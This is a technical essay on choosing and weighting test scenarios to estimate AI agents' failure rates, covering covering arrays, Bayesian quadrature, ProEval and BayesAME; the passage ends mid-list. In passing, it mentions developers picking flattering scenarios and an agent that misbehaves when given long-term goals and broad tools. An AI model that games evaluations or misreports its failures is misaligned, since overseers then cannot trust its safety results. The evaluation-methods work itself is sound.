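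Extremes are also hard to avoid. In ten dimensions, 65% of the unit cube's volume lies within 0.05 of a face, so about two-thirds of uniformly drawn scenarios are close to the limit on at least one condition. An evaluator who tests only moderate settings leaves out most of the parameter space.

These are worst-case results for surfaces that may vary in every direction at once. A few hundred tests can still give good predictions if the response depends mainly on a few conditions and simple combinations of them. Pronzato recommends surrogates built on that assumption, but the evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which conditions matter most.

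### When only a few conditions matter

As a precaution, an evaluator can choose a design that stays well spread even if some conditions turn out to have no effect. A grid with five conversation lengths and five numbers of tools has 25 scenarios. If the number of tools has no effect, the evaluator has tested only five different lengths, five times each. A Latin hypercube with 25 scenarios would have tested 25 different lengths.

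Latin hypercubes give this protection for single conditions, and maximum projection designs extend it to pairs, triples and larger groups. For every pair of tests, the algorithm multiplies the squared differences on all the conditions. It then chooses tests that keep the average reciprocal of these products small. If two tests have nearly the same value on even one condition, their product is close to zero and its reciprocal is very large, which raises the average.

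A well-spread design can still estimate simple effects poorly. Karl (2026), in *A Sphericity Filter for Space-Filling Designs in Noisy Experiments*, addressed this problem after a drug-formulation study in which the initial design seemed to provide too little information about an important interaction. Karl generates several hundred space-filling designs and chooses one that scores well both on spread and on balanced precision for a simple working model. In simulations, this reduced typical prediction error by only 1.4% to 3.3% compared with choosing on spread alone, but the gain was larger for the worst designs. In one setting with few runs to spare, the average standard error of predictions among the worst tenth of designs fell by about a quarter. The calculation requires no agent runs, so even a small gain is worth having.

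Another approach is **screening**, which means finding out which conditions matter so that later tests can concentrate on them. Changing one condition at a time from a single baseline can miss interactions, so Morris proposed in 1991 making these changes from many different starting points. In the earlier example of an agent that fails only with both a long-term goal and broad tool access, adding the tools raises the failure rate by 80 points when the starting point includes the goal and has no effect otherwise, which reveals the interaction. With p conditions and l starting points, the plan takes l × (p + 1) scenarios, or 104 for twelve conditions and eight starting points.

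To measure how much condition i matters, Yu and Joseph use

Vᵢ = (1/2l) × (sum over the l starts of the squared change in response when condition i changes)

which estimates the part of the response's variance that involves condition i, including its interactions. Morris's random starting points can leave large parts of the space empty, so Yu and Joseph choose them to fill the space as well as possible. They tested these designs on a function with eight original inputs and twelve weak ones, using 168 runs. Their designs correctly classed the negligible inputs as negligible in most repetitions. Ordinary space-filling designs, which need a surrogate to estimate each input's importance, left many weak inputs above the cut-off and badly underestimated the most important one.

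Unlike those functions, an agent can produce different outputs when the same scenario is repeated. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time regardless of how some condition is set, and the evaluator runs each scenario ten times. The measured rates will still differ by chance, so Vᵢ will average 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016. Without noise, a condition would have to shift the failure rate by about 18 percentage points at every start to give the same value. The evaluator has to estimate this noise and subtract it, because otherwise even a condition with no effect will appear to matter.

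Screening also uses up runs. In another of Yu and Joseph's tests, the function was mostly flat, with local ripples and a sharp basin in the centre. An agent that behaves well almost everywhere and fails in one small region has a similar response surface. With twelve nearly inert inputs added to the eight that mattered, ordinary space-filling designs gave better predictions than the screening designs. Of the 168 screening runs, 96 changed only an added input, leaving 72 distinct combinations of the original eight. Splitting the budget about evenly between screening and unrestricted space-filling runs made the screening designs competitive again, and this is probably the safer choice for someone who has to choose all the tests in advance. Adaptive designs, which use earlier results to choose each test, avoid some of this waste.

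### Scenarios made of categories

Karl's drug study included a condition with no natural scale, the type of lipid. Karl measured coverage within each type and averaged the results, which avoids having to define a distance between types. An evaluator could do the same with an agent's roles, given enough tests to cover the other conditions within each role.

When most conditions are categories, it makes more sense to count combinations than to measure distances. A full factorial design tests every combination, which for ten on/off conditions means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scenarios. A **covering array** is a much smaller set in which every pair of conditions appears in every combination (both on, both off, and each on without the other). For these ten conditions, six scenarios are enough.

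| Scenario | Conditions switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each condition is on in exactly three of the last five scenarios, and no two conditions have the same three. Two groups of three out of five must overlap, so any two conditions are on together at least once. The groups also differ, so each condition is on at least once while the other is off, and both are off in scenario 1.

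This array would catch the agent that fails only when it has both a long-term goal and broad tool access, if the evaluator repeats each scenario often enough to see the failure. It might miss an agent that needs three conditions to fail. Each pair of A, F and G is switched on together in some scenario, but no scenario switches on all three, and the same is true of 30 of the 120 possible trios. A failure also doesn't show which conditions caused it, since scenario 2 alone contains 15 pairs of switched-on conditions.

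Twelve scenarios are enough to include every on/off combination of any three of the ten conditions. A design that Plackett and Burman published in 1946 does this. It also includes each on/off combination of any two conditions exactly three times, so the evaluator can compare average failure rates with each condition on and off. The extra coverage is worth going from six scenarios to twelve. The number of scenarios needed rises quickly when conditions have more values. For example, two conditions with eight values each need 64 scenarios just to cover their own pairs.

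Covering combinations is a different aim from minimising fill distance. With on–off conditions, the natural distance between two scenarios is the number of conditions on which they differ. The scenario with only A, C, F, G and J on differs from each of the six scenarios in the table on five conditions. Two tests, one with everything off and one with everything on, would do just as well by this measure, because every scenario is within five conditions of at least one of them. But those two tests include only half the combinations of any two conditions, since they never turn one on and leave the other off. *Minimax Distance Designs In 2-Level Factorial-Experiments* (John, Johnson and colleagues, 1995) presents minimax designs for two-level conditions that compare favourably with designs chosen by classical criteria. An evaluator who fears one dangerous pair of conditions should still check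 that the design contains every pair.

### Distance between prompts

Evaluators often have a collection of prompts or tasks but no list of conditions that would generate them. They can still pick a varied subset by using a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and applying farthest-first selection to the distances between embeddings. But an embedding reflects a text's topic and wording, which may not predict how an agent will behave. For example, "You may delete files without asking" and "You may not delete files without asking" differ by one word and probably have similar embeddings.

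*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tested how much the description matters, using machine-learning benchmarks. They described each dataset by a list of numbers, chose between 2 and 20 datasets, and measured how well the ranking of models on that subset matched the ranking on the whole benchmark. Their version of farthest-first selection begins with the dataset farthest from the average. They repeated each comparison 200 times, each time choosing from a random 80% of the datasets.

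The table shows the average error in a model's rank, over all subset sizes, for random subsets and for the better of two versions of farthest-first selection.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Random subsets | Farthest-first | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 | 1.73 | 1.43 | 17% |
| Language tasks | 57 | 1.47 | 1.19 | 19% |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 6% |

In recommender systems, no method beat random subsets on rank correlation, which measures how well a subset preserves the overall order of the models. The descriptions used there included features such as the number of users and the density of ratings, and Gusev and Zaytsev conclude that these don't capture what separates one model from another. For time series and language tasks, the reported results use whichever description worked best with each method. These results somewhat overstate the gains, because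 an evaluator couldn't have known in advance which description would work best.

To isolate the effect of the descriptions, Gusev and Zaytsev also built artificial benchmarks in which they controlled what determined each model's score. Farthest-first selection cut the rank error by 47% compared with random subsets when the descriptions closely reflected those factors, but by only 6% when unrelated noise dominated the descriptions.

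They also prove an upper bound on the error of a surrogate's predictions, and this bound falls as farthest-first selection adds datasets. The proof assumes that performance varies smoothly with the description, and the bound weakens rapidly as the description gets longer. For the language tasks, which had descriptions of 768 numbers, the proof's limit on the fill distance with 20 chosen datasets is about 500 times the largest distance between any two datasets, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the method worked on language tasks. Perhaps it worked because the datasets vary in only a few important ways, despite their long descriptions.

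Preserving a ranking is also easier than finding rare failures. Even within the study, results depended on the purpose. For language tasks, farthest-first subsets matched the overall ranking better than random ones but did worse on a score for identifying the top model. An evaluator who wants to use embeddings to choose safety scenarios can first check them against results from older models. If prompts with similar embeddings didn't produce similar failure rates in those models, the evaluator has little reason to expect farthest-first selection to beat a random draw.

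## How can a few weighted scenarios estimate an average?

Space-filling designs treat every part of the parameter space as equally important, but a forecast of incidents needs the average failure rate in use. In symbols, this is

S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

where f(x) is the response in scenario x and p is the usage distribution. If the parameter space is a finite list, the integral becomes a sum. For the imaginary assistant of earlier sections, S is 0.435%.

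The simplest approach is to draw n scenarios at random from p and average the results. The standard error is the standard deviation of the response across scenarios, divided by √n. For the assistant, that standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a random sample of 100 conversations gives a standard error of 0.3 points. That is about two-thirds of the average, even if the evaluator measures each failure rate exactly. Reducing the error to 0.03 points takes 10,000 conversations.

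Random sampling doesn't use what the evaluator knows about f. If conversations of 80 and 81 turns almost always give the same result, there is little point in testing both. **Bayesian quadrature** uses this kind of knowledge to choose scenarios and weight their results ("quadrature" is an old word for calculating an area). *Probabilistic Integration* (Briol, Oates and colleagues, 2015) credits Persi Diaconis in 1988 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1991 with developing the idea independently. O'Hagan named the method. *Bayesian Quadrature* (Mahsereci and Karvonen, 2026), the first comprehensive survey, traces the method's mathematics to work by Suldin in 1959 and Larkin in the 1970s.

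### Gaussian processes and kernels

The method starts by modelling the response surface as a **Gaussian process**, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of scenarios jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. One can picture it as a collection of possible response surfaces, some more probable than others. Each test rules out the surfaces that disagree with its result. The surrogates in the tidal-turbine and knee-prosthesis examples were Gaussian processes.

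Two functions specify a Gaussian process. The mean m(x) is the best guess at the response before any tests. The **kernel** k(x, x′) is the covariance of the responses in two scenarios, which measures how strongly they vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−distance(x, x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where σ sets how far responses typically stray from the mean and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. If ℓ is 20 turns, the responses in two conversations that differ by 10 turns have a correlation of 0.88, and at a difference of 40 turns the correlation is 0.14.

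After a test in scenario a, the best guess at the response in any other scenario x becomes

m(x) + [k(x, a) / k(a, a)] × (f(a) − m(a))

If the failure rate at 100 turns is 10 points higher than expected, the prediction rises by 8.8 points for 110 turns and by 1.4 points for 140 turns.

The kernel therefore makes the smoothness assumption more specific. Surfaces drawn with the squared exponential kernel are extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order. Matérn kernels have an extra parameter that controls how many derivatives the surfaces have, so an evaluator who expects a rougher surface can set it lower.

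### From the kernel to the weights

Suppose the mean is zero (if not, subtract it from every response first). An evaluator tests scenarios x₁, …, x_N and estimates S by the weighted sum Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ). The best weights are those with the smallest expected squared error over all the surfaces in the Gaussian process. Expanding the square gives

E[(S − Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ))²] = v − 2 Σ wᵢ zᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

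with

zᵢ = ∫ k(x, xᵢ) p(x) dx and v = ∬ k(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′

Here zᵢ is the kernel averaged over the usage distribution, which is the covariance between the response in scenario i and the overall average S. The number v is the variance of S before any tests. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives N equations,

Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) wⱼ = zᵢ for each i

In matrix form these are Kw = z, where K is the table of kernel values for every pair of tests. The solution is w = K⁻¹z, and the expected squared error that remains is

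V = v − Σ wᵢ zᵢ

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) describes another way to reach the same answer, which is to put a probability distribution on functions, evaluate the function at some points, update the distribution by Bayes' rule, and average the updated prediction. With a Gaussian process, the updated distribution of S is normal, with mean Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) and variance V.

A test gets a large weight if its response is correlated with the responses in much of the model's use. Two nearly identical tests share the weight that one of them would have had alone. The weights need not add up to 1, and some can be negative. In an example with 100 tests, Huszár and Duvenaud (2012), in *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature*, obtained several negative weights and a total of 0.93. The prior mean in effect gets the remaining 0.07. If the prior mean is a failure rate of zero,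 this usually pulls the estimate down, which is the wrong direction for a cautious safety report. An evaluator can avoid this by treating the prior mean as an unknown constant and estimating it from the tests, which makes the weights add up to 1.

For a finite list of test prompts, the integrals become sums and the kernel becomes a table of covariances. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind method for evaluating AI, can fill in that table from other models' results on the same prompts.

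### One test, then two

A small example can be worked by hand. Let x be the length of a conversation as a fraction of 200 turns, with all lengths equally common, and suppose the agent never fails at length zero, so f(0) = 0. The kernel is

k(s, t) = min(s, t)

which describes Brownian motion, the path of a random walk with tiny independent steps. The variance of the response grows in proportion to length, because a longer walk can stray further.

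With one test at length a, the kernel average is

z = ∫₀¹ min(s, a) ds = a²/2 + a(1 − a) = a − a²/2

The matrix K is just the number k(a, a) = a, so the weight is z/a = 1 − a/2. The variance of S before testing is v = 1/3, which leaves

V = 1/3 − a(1 − a/2)²

The derivative of the subtracted term, (1 − a/2)(1 − 3a/2), is zero at a = 2/3, so the best single test is at 133 turns. The weight there is 2/3 and the variance is 1/3 − 8/27 = 1/27. A test in the middle, at 100 turns, would leave a variance of 5/96, which is 41% larger.

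The weight can also be derived geometrically. Given one result, f(a), the best guess at the response surface rises in a straight line from zero to f(a), then stays flat. The area under it is a × f(a)/2 + (1 − a) × f(a), or (1 − a/2) × f(a), so the weight is 1 − a/2.

With two tests, the best lengths are 2/5 and 4/5, or 80 and 160 turns. Their kernel averages are 8/25 and 12/25, so the equations for the weights are

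(2/5)w₁ + (2/5)w₂ = 8/25
(2/5)w₁ + (4/5)w₂ = 12/25

Both weights come out at 2/5. The variance is 1/3 − (2/5)(8/25 + 12/25) = 1/75.

These lengths are best because they minimise the total variance from the untested stretches. According to Mahsereci and Karvonen's formula, a stretch of length g with known responses at both ends adds g³/12 to the variance. The last stretch, of length h, has a known response at only one end and adds h³/3. The total is smallest when the last stretch is half as long as each of the others. With two tests, this gives stretches of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. If the evaluator also tests at length 1, every stretch has a known response at both ends, and the estimate is the area under straight lines joining the results, as in the trapezoidal rule.

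If an evaluator chose the best single test first, at 2/3, the best second test to add would be at 1/3. The variance would be 1/54, 39% more than for the best pair. Briol and colleagues note that finding the best set of tests is NP-hard in general, which means that no known fast method always succeeds. In practice, people often add one test at a time and accept some loss of accuracy.

The table compares three ways of estimating S when the response surface comes from this Gaussian process. In the middle column, the tests are at the midpoints of equal intervals and have equal weight.

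| Tests | Random, equal weights | Evenly spaced, equal weights | Bayesian quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/27 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/48 | 1/75 |
| 10 | 1/60 | 1/1200 | 1/1323 |

With ten tests, even spacing reduces the expected squared error by a factor of 20. The weights and positions of Bayesian quadrature reduce it by only another 9%. So when usage is uniform and the evaluator can place ten tests freely along one condition, a plain average of evenly spaced tests is nearly as good as Bayesian quadrature. The weights are more useful when there are very few tests, usage is uneven, or the tests were chosen for some other purpose.

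### An error estimate that ignores the results

The formula for V depends on the test locations and the kernel, but not on the responses. With a fixed kernel, an evaluator can therefore compute the whole design, including the weights and the standard error, before running any tests, and then run them all in parallel. A developer could also publish the scenarios and weights in advance, which would make it harder to pick flattering scenarios after seeing the results.

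The drawback is that surprising results do not widen the stated error. Multiplying the kernel by σ², with σ in percentage points, gives the error in percentage points. Here σ is 30 points, meaning that the failure rate at 200 turns is typically about 30 points from zero. If the agent fails in 10% of conversations at 80 turns and 30% at 160, the estimated average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 16%, with a standard error of 30 × √(1/75) = 3.5 points. If it fails in 5% and 85% instead, the estimate is 36%, with the same standard error. But under this kernel, a rise of 80 points between the two tests is more than four standard deviations, so it is much more likely that σ is too small or that the surface is not like a random walk.

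The usual remedy is to estimate σ from the results. For this kernel, the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ² is the average of (change in response)²/(change in length) over the stretches between known responses. The first pair of results gives a σ of 25 points and a standard error of 2.9. The second gives a σ of 90 points and a standard error of 10.3. The evaluator can still fix the locations in advance, because σ doesn't affect which locations are best.

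This remedy doesn't work when no test finds a failure, which is common in safety evaluations. The estimate of σ is then zero, and so is the standard error, although two tests without a failure are little evidence about the other lengths. A sensible evaluator would take σ from another source, such as older models' results.

These calculations assume that each test gives the exact response. If the evaluator runs each scenario 20 times and observes the 10% and 30% failure rates, chance variation between runs adds a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, more than the 3.5 from untested lengths. With 200 runs per scenario, it adds about 1.5. The standard adjustment adds each test's noise variance to the corresponding diagonal entry of K, which gives noisier tests less weight. Mahsereci and Karvonen found only one substantial analysis of Bayesian quadrature with noisy results, so the theory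 is less developed for noisy tests than for deterministic computer simulations.

A Gaussian process also gives some probability to failure rates below 0% or above 100%. Some versions of the method rule out negative values by modelling f as the square or exponential of a Gaussian process. These versions no longer have an exact formula for S, and their stated error does depend on the results.

### The worst-case reading

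An evaluator may not believe that a model's response surface was drawn at random from anything. But √V has a second meaning that doesn't require this. Every kernel comes with a norm, written ‖f‖, which measures the size and roughness of a function. For the kernel min(s, t), the squared norm is

‖f‖² = ∫₀¹ f′(x)² dx

for functions that start at zero. The number √V is the largest possible error over all functions whose norm is at most 1. For any function with a finite norm,

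|S − Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ)| ≤ ‖f‖ × √V

and the Bayesian quadrature weights make this guarantee as tight as possible for the chosen tests.

The function with the largest error is always zero at every tested scenario. When the only test is at 133 turns, this function describes an agent that never fails at 0 or 133 turns but fails 29% of the time at 67 and 200 turns. Its average failure rate is 19%, but the estimate is zero. This failure rate and one that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% both have a norm of 1, so they are equally rough by this measure. For the steady climb, the same test gives an estimate of 44% against a true average of 50%.

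Like the Lipschitz constant L, the norm is unknown in practice, and test results can give a lower bound on it but not an upper one. The two interpretations of √V also apply to different functions. Surfaces drawn from a Gaussian process are generally too rough to have a finite norm under that process's kernel, so the worst-case guarantee does not cover them.

Huszár and Duvenaud used the worst-case reading to connect Bayesian quadrature with **kernel herding**, a method for summarising a distribution with a few points. Herding adds one scenario at a time, favouring those similar to much of p and penalising those similar to ones already chosen. It is designed to minimise the same worst-case error as Bayesian quadrature, but it gives every scenario a weight of 1/N, so for the same scenarios the Bayesian quadrature weights can never have a larger worst-case error. In one example, 8 weighted scenarios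 had the same worst-case error as 20 equally weighted ones from herding.

### Smoothness, dimension and the wrong kernel

The error of random sampling shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many tests, however many conditions there are and however rough the surface. Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Deterministic Kernel-Based Quadrature Rules in Misspecified Settings*, proved that the worst-case error of Bayesian quadrature shrinks in proportion to n^(−r/d) if the fill distance shrinks as fast as it does for a regular grid. Here d is the number of conditions, and r is roughly the number of derivatives the response surface has, which must be more than d/2. No deterministic method has a better worst-case rate for functions of that smoothness.

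With one condition and two derivatives, halving the error takes only 1.4 times as many tests. With twelve conditions, as in the UK AI Security Institute's study, the theorem applies only if the surface has at least seven derivatives, and with seven, halving the error still takes 3.3 times as many tests. This is barely better than random sampling, and it assumes a much smoother surface than there is reason to expect from an AI agent. The practical case for Bayesian quadrature therefore depends on the surface varying mainly with a few conditions, or on a kernel learned from other models.

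The proof also applies only when the tests cover the parameter space densely. Kanagawa and colleagues give a formula for how small the fill distance must be. For two conditions scaled from 0 to 1 and a surface with two derivatives, meeting that limit takes more than 60,000 tests. The method can do well with far fewer, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Evaluators will usually choose a kernel that doesn't match the true surface. The main result of the 2017 paper covers kernels that are too smooth. If the true surface has only s derivatives and the kernel is suited to surfaces with more, the error still shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/d), provided the tests are evenly spread. This is the best possible rate for surfaces with s derivatives. An evaluator who doesn't know s can therefore still achieve it by choosing a kernel that is at least that smooth.

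"Evenly spread" here means that the fill distance is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest distance between two tests. Gaps are harmful, but so are tests that lie very close together. If two neighbouring tests give different results, a very smooth surrogate has to fit a steep slope between them and may overshoot elsewhere. A maximin design protects against this by keeping tests apart.

*Convergence guarantees for kernel-based quadrature rules in misspecified settings* (Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu, 2016) had already shown that, for tests at random locations, a convergence rate of n^(−b) can slow to n^(−θb), where θ is between 0 and 1 and measures how smooth the true surface is relative to the assumption. If b is 1 and θ is 1/2, the rate becomes n^(−1/2), the same as for plain random sampling.

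The 2017 theorem requires s to be at least 1, so the surface must have a continuous first derivative. It gives no guarantee for a failure rate that jumps at a threshold, where even the two-test rule above can badly misestimate the average.

### What should p be?

For an ordinary deployment, p should be a forecast of how people will use the model. Logs from an earlier model are a natural starting point, but a new model may attract different users or take on longer tasks. The mix of scenarios in a test suite is rarely a good substitute for this forecast. The UK researchers' random draws, for example, gave an even mix of scenarios that no real group of users would produce.

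If p changes, the evaluator needs to recalculate the weights but can still use the test results. Suppose that, in the two-test example, usage becomes proportional to conversation length (p(x) = 2x), so long conversations are more common. Recalculating the kernel averages changes the weights from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.32 and 0.63. With failure rates of 10% and 30% at the two tested lengths, the estimated average rises from 16% to 22%. The standard error rises from 3.5 to 4.0 points, partly because the evaluator chose the test lengths for a different p. If a safety report included its responses and kernel, each customer could repeat this calculation for its own usage.

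Bayesian quadrature can neglect rare scenarios that contribute much of the harm. Suppose an evaluator treats the imaginary assistant's short, medium and long conversations as unrelated, with a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 10 points for each. Each weight then equals that length's share of use. With two tests, the method chooses short and medium conversations, because these make up 99% of use. It estimates the average as 0.135% with a standard error of 0.1 points, but the true average is 0.435%. The method would test long conversations instead of medium ones only if the prior standard deviation for long ones were more than 40 points. An evaluator who suspects that long conversations are dangerous has to put that suspicion into the kernel before choosing the tests.

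When an attacker chooses the scenario, the right target is the highest response among the scenarios the attacker can reach, rather than an average over p. No average of these responses can exceed that maximum. The imaginary assistant's average failure rate is under half a percent, but an attacker who has learned that long conversations work will get the harmful behaviour in 30% of attempts. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 97%.

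A separate p for attackers, estimated from records of past attacks, would depend on f, because attackers abandon scenarios that don't work and share the ones that do. Records of attacks on an older model mostly show where that model was weak. If the developer has fixed those weaknesses, an average weighted by the old attacks will be low, even if the new model fails badly in a scenario that nobody had reason to try before.

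## Does choosing tests beat drawing them at random?

Bayesian quadrature beats random sampling only if its kernel is roughly right. Evaluators of AI models can often base a kernel on older models' results on the same tests, whereas engineers with a new simulator usually have no such data. Most experiments so far use a fixed suite of questions as the parameter space and estimate a model's average score on the whole suite from a small part of it. Older models' results tend to improve these estimates. Choosing the questions carefully adds less, and with a poor kernel it can give worse estimates than drawing them at random.

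### A kernel made from older models' results

In ProEval, Huang and colleagues build the kernel from **reference models**, which have already answered every question in the suite. The prior mean for a question is the share of reference models that failed it. The kernel for questions i and j is the covariance of those failures,

k(i, j) = Σ over r of (yᵣᵢ − mᵢ)(yᵣⱼ − mⱼ) / (M − 1)

where M is the number of reference models, yᵣᵢ is 1 if model r failed question i and 0 if it passed, and mᵢ is the prior mean. Imagine a suite of four prompts and three reference models.

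| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | fails | fails | passes | 2/3 |
| **Prompt 2** | fails | fails | passes | 2/3 |
| **Prompt 3** | passes | passes | fails | 1/3 |
| **Prompt 4** | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

The results on prompts 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1, and those on prompts 1 and 3 have a correlation of −1. If we ignore noise, testing a new model on prompt 1 is enough to predict the other three results. If the model fails, the surrogate predicts that it will also fail prompt 2 and pass the other two, an average failure rate of 50%. If it passes, the surrogate predicts a failure on prompt 3 alone, or 25%. A method with good reference models can therefore get close to the right average after one or two tests.

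No reference model failed prompt 4, so its variance is zero, and so is its covariance with every other prompt. The surrogate therefore predicts with certainty that a new model will pass it, whatever the results on the other prompts, and the selection rule assigns no value to testing it. If the new model fails on prompts 1, 2 and 4, the true failure rate is 75%, but the estimate is 50% with a stated error of zero. The method can therefore miss a failure that no earlier model showed, which may be the most important result in the suite for a safety evaluator.

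### How ProEval compares with random sampling

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval on 16 models and nine datasets, which cover mathematics, reasoning, law, questions about images, and safety. In the safety datasets, the model judges whether content is unsafe and fails when it disagrees with human raters. These datasets therefore measure how well the model recognises unsafe content, not how often it misbehaves itself.

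In the main result, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer tests than competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true average. This range comes from four of the datasets and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers counted tests until the estimate first came within that margin. This requires knowing the true average, so an evaluator can't use the measure to decide when to stop testing.

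The measure also favours methods with a good starting guess. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%. A plain average can't come within one percentage point of that before the tenth test, because with nine or fewer results it is either 0% or at least 11.1%. A method whose prior mean is 10.5% may be that close after its first test, and it gets full credit even if later results move its estimate out of that range.

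It is fairer to compare methods after the same number of tests. Huang and colleagues also report the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash after testing 1% of each dataset. The errors below are in percentage points, averaged over the nine datasets.

| Source of the kernel | Tests drawn at random | Tests chosen by ProEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 6.7 | n/a |
| Past scores | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Prompt text, standard embeddings | 9.2 | 10.6 |
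| Prompt text, tuned embeddings | 5.6 | 7.3 |

When its kernel is built from past scores, ProEval cuts the error by 60% even with random tests, and choosing the tests cuts the remaining error by a little under half. When the kernel is built from prompt text, choosing the tests increases the average error. With chosen tests, the standard embeddings give a larger error than the plain average of random tests on seven of the nine datasets, and the tuned embeddings do so on five.

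Both do worse than random sampling on DICES, a set of conversations that people have rated for safety. Their errors are 17.8 and 25.3 points, against 10.0 for random sampling. The kernel from past scores has an error of 6.7 points, its worst result on any dataset. The topic and wording of a conversation evidently don't predict well where this model disagrees with human raters.

Individual results here depend heavily on chance. DICES has 350 conversations, so a 1% budget is three or four tests. The figures for random tests average five runs, while each figure for chosen tests comes from a single fixed selection. One variant replaced a prior mean informed by other models with a flat 50%, and the error on a dataset of image questions fell from 17.7 points to 1.6, a bigger improvement than discarding information should produce. The averages are more reliable than the result for any one dataset,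 but they still describe only one model.

Unsuitable reference models can raise the error up to 100-fold. To prevent this, ProEval groups models by their results on other benchmarks and uses only the reference models in the new model's group. ProEval gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three members. This is a sensible safeguard, but it requires results for the new model on other benchmarks. Also, models that fail the same mathematics problems may not share a tendency to deceive users.

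When Huang and colleagues also treated Gemini 2.5 Flash as a model with no earlier results, the kernel built from past scores still beat random sampling on all nine datasets, with an average error of 1.9 points. However, the study's 16 models include later and stronger ones, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, whereas a developer testing its most capable model so far has no scores from stronger models to use.

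### When the new model is stronger than the reference models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Drawing questions at random and predicting the missing results with a regression fitted to the reference models did better than most of the methods. When the new models were stronger than the reference models, every method became much less accurate, and few beat the plain average of a random sample.

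One method that consistently did so adapts a technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It draws the tests at random, uses the reference models to predict the result of each question, and then calculates

estimate = average result on the tested questions + (average prediction for all questions − average prediction for the tested questions)

Suppose a model fails 12% of the tested questions, and the predicted failure rate averages 10% for those questions and 8% for the whole suite. The sample seems to be two points harder than the suite, so we subtract two points and estimate that the model would fail 10% of the suite. If the predictions are worthless, this correction mostly adds noise, but it has little tendency to push the estimate up or down because the tested questions were drawn at random.

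The gains were modest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting benchmark scores fails "just when it is most needed", on new models whose capabilities are unknown.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern on seven datasets. They took reference models from the bottom 50% or 70% of the ranking, tested methods on the top 30%, and allowed each method a tenth of the questions. Random sampling beat every method except AIPW on all four measures of accuracy. But when the new models resembled the reference models, random sampling and AIPW did significantly worse than the best methods. To choose between the approaches, an evaluator would need to know in advance how much a new model resembles its predecessors.

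### A reply, and a rule for stopping

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesAME* that this scepticism about choosing tests goes too far. Their method, also from Google DeepMind, treats two questions as close together if the reference models had similar scores on them. It applies a squared exponential kernel to that distance and picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the average. Adding embeddings of the prompts brought no tangible improvement.

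Unlike ProEval's measure of success, BayesAME's stopping rule doesn't require the true answer. Testing stops once the estimate has moved by no more than a set amount (half a percentage point in the experiments) over a recent run of tests and the 95% interval for the average is narrower than a limit the user chooses. The interval comes from the Gaussian process, so testing can still stop too early if the kernel rules out a group of failures.

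BayesAME also draws questions at random when many of them have identical scores across the reference models, because its kernel cannot distinguish them. This happens often with pass/fail results. In the test closest to evaluating a new frontier model, the researchers set aside the ten best models as targets, discarded the next 20%, and drew reference models from the rest. BayesAME's error was 10% to 31% lower than that of a plain random average on six pass/fail benchmarks. Most of this improvement came from adjusting the estimate, since BayesAME had drawn its questions at random on four of the six. On the other two, choosing questions lowered the error by 5% and 9% compared with using the same surrogate with random questions.

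Choosing tests helped more when the scores were graded, such as the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The reduction was then between 0% and 27%, depending on the benchmark. Safety evaluators could get graded scores by rating the severity of each failure or by running each scenario several times, though repeated runs use up part of the saving.

In the same experiments, ProEval did worse than a plain random average in 23 of 24 comparisons, and with stronger target models its error was about five to sixteen times as large. This is partly because the measure gives more weight to errors made after much of the suite has been tested. A plain average becomes exact once every question has a result, but ProEval's estimate may not, and Huang and colleagues designed it for very small budgets. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also switched off the rule that lets ProEval give no estimate.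 Their results show that ProEval is a poor choice for a long evaluation of a model unlike its references, but are weaker evidence about its accuracy after ten tests.

### Avoiding unlucky samples

A random sample can be unlucky, and the models tested on it then tend to be wrong in the same direction. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, give a formula for this shared error. If k questions are drawn from N, the average error across M models has a standard deviation of about

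s = σ × √[(N − k) / (k(N − 1))] × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across questions and ρ is the typical correlation between two models' scores. Take 100 questions from 1,000, with σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5. For a large number of models, s is 3.4 percentage points, so about one sample in twenty makes the models look better or worse by more than 6.6 points on average. Testing more models doesn't help, because ρ stays the same. The shared error largely cancels when an evaluator compares two models on the same sample, but not when a safety report states how often a model fails.

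Their remedy, BestRand, has four steps.

1. Draw a random pool of questions, four times as large as the sample needed.
2. Run five "probe" models on the pool.
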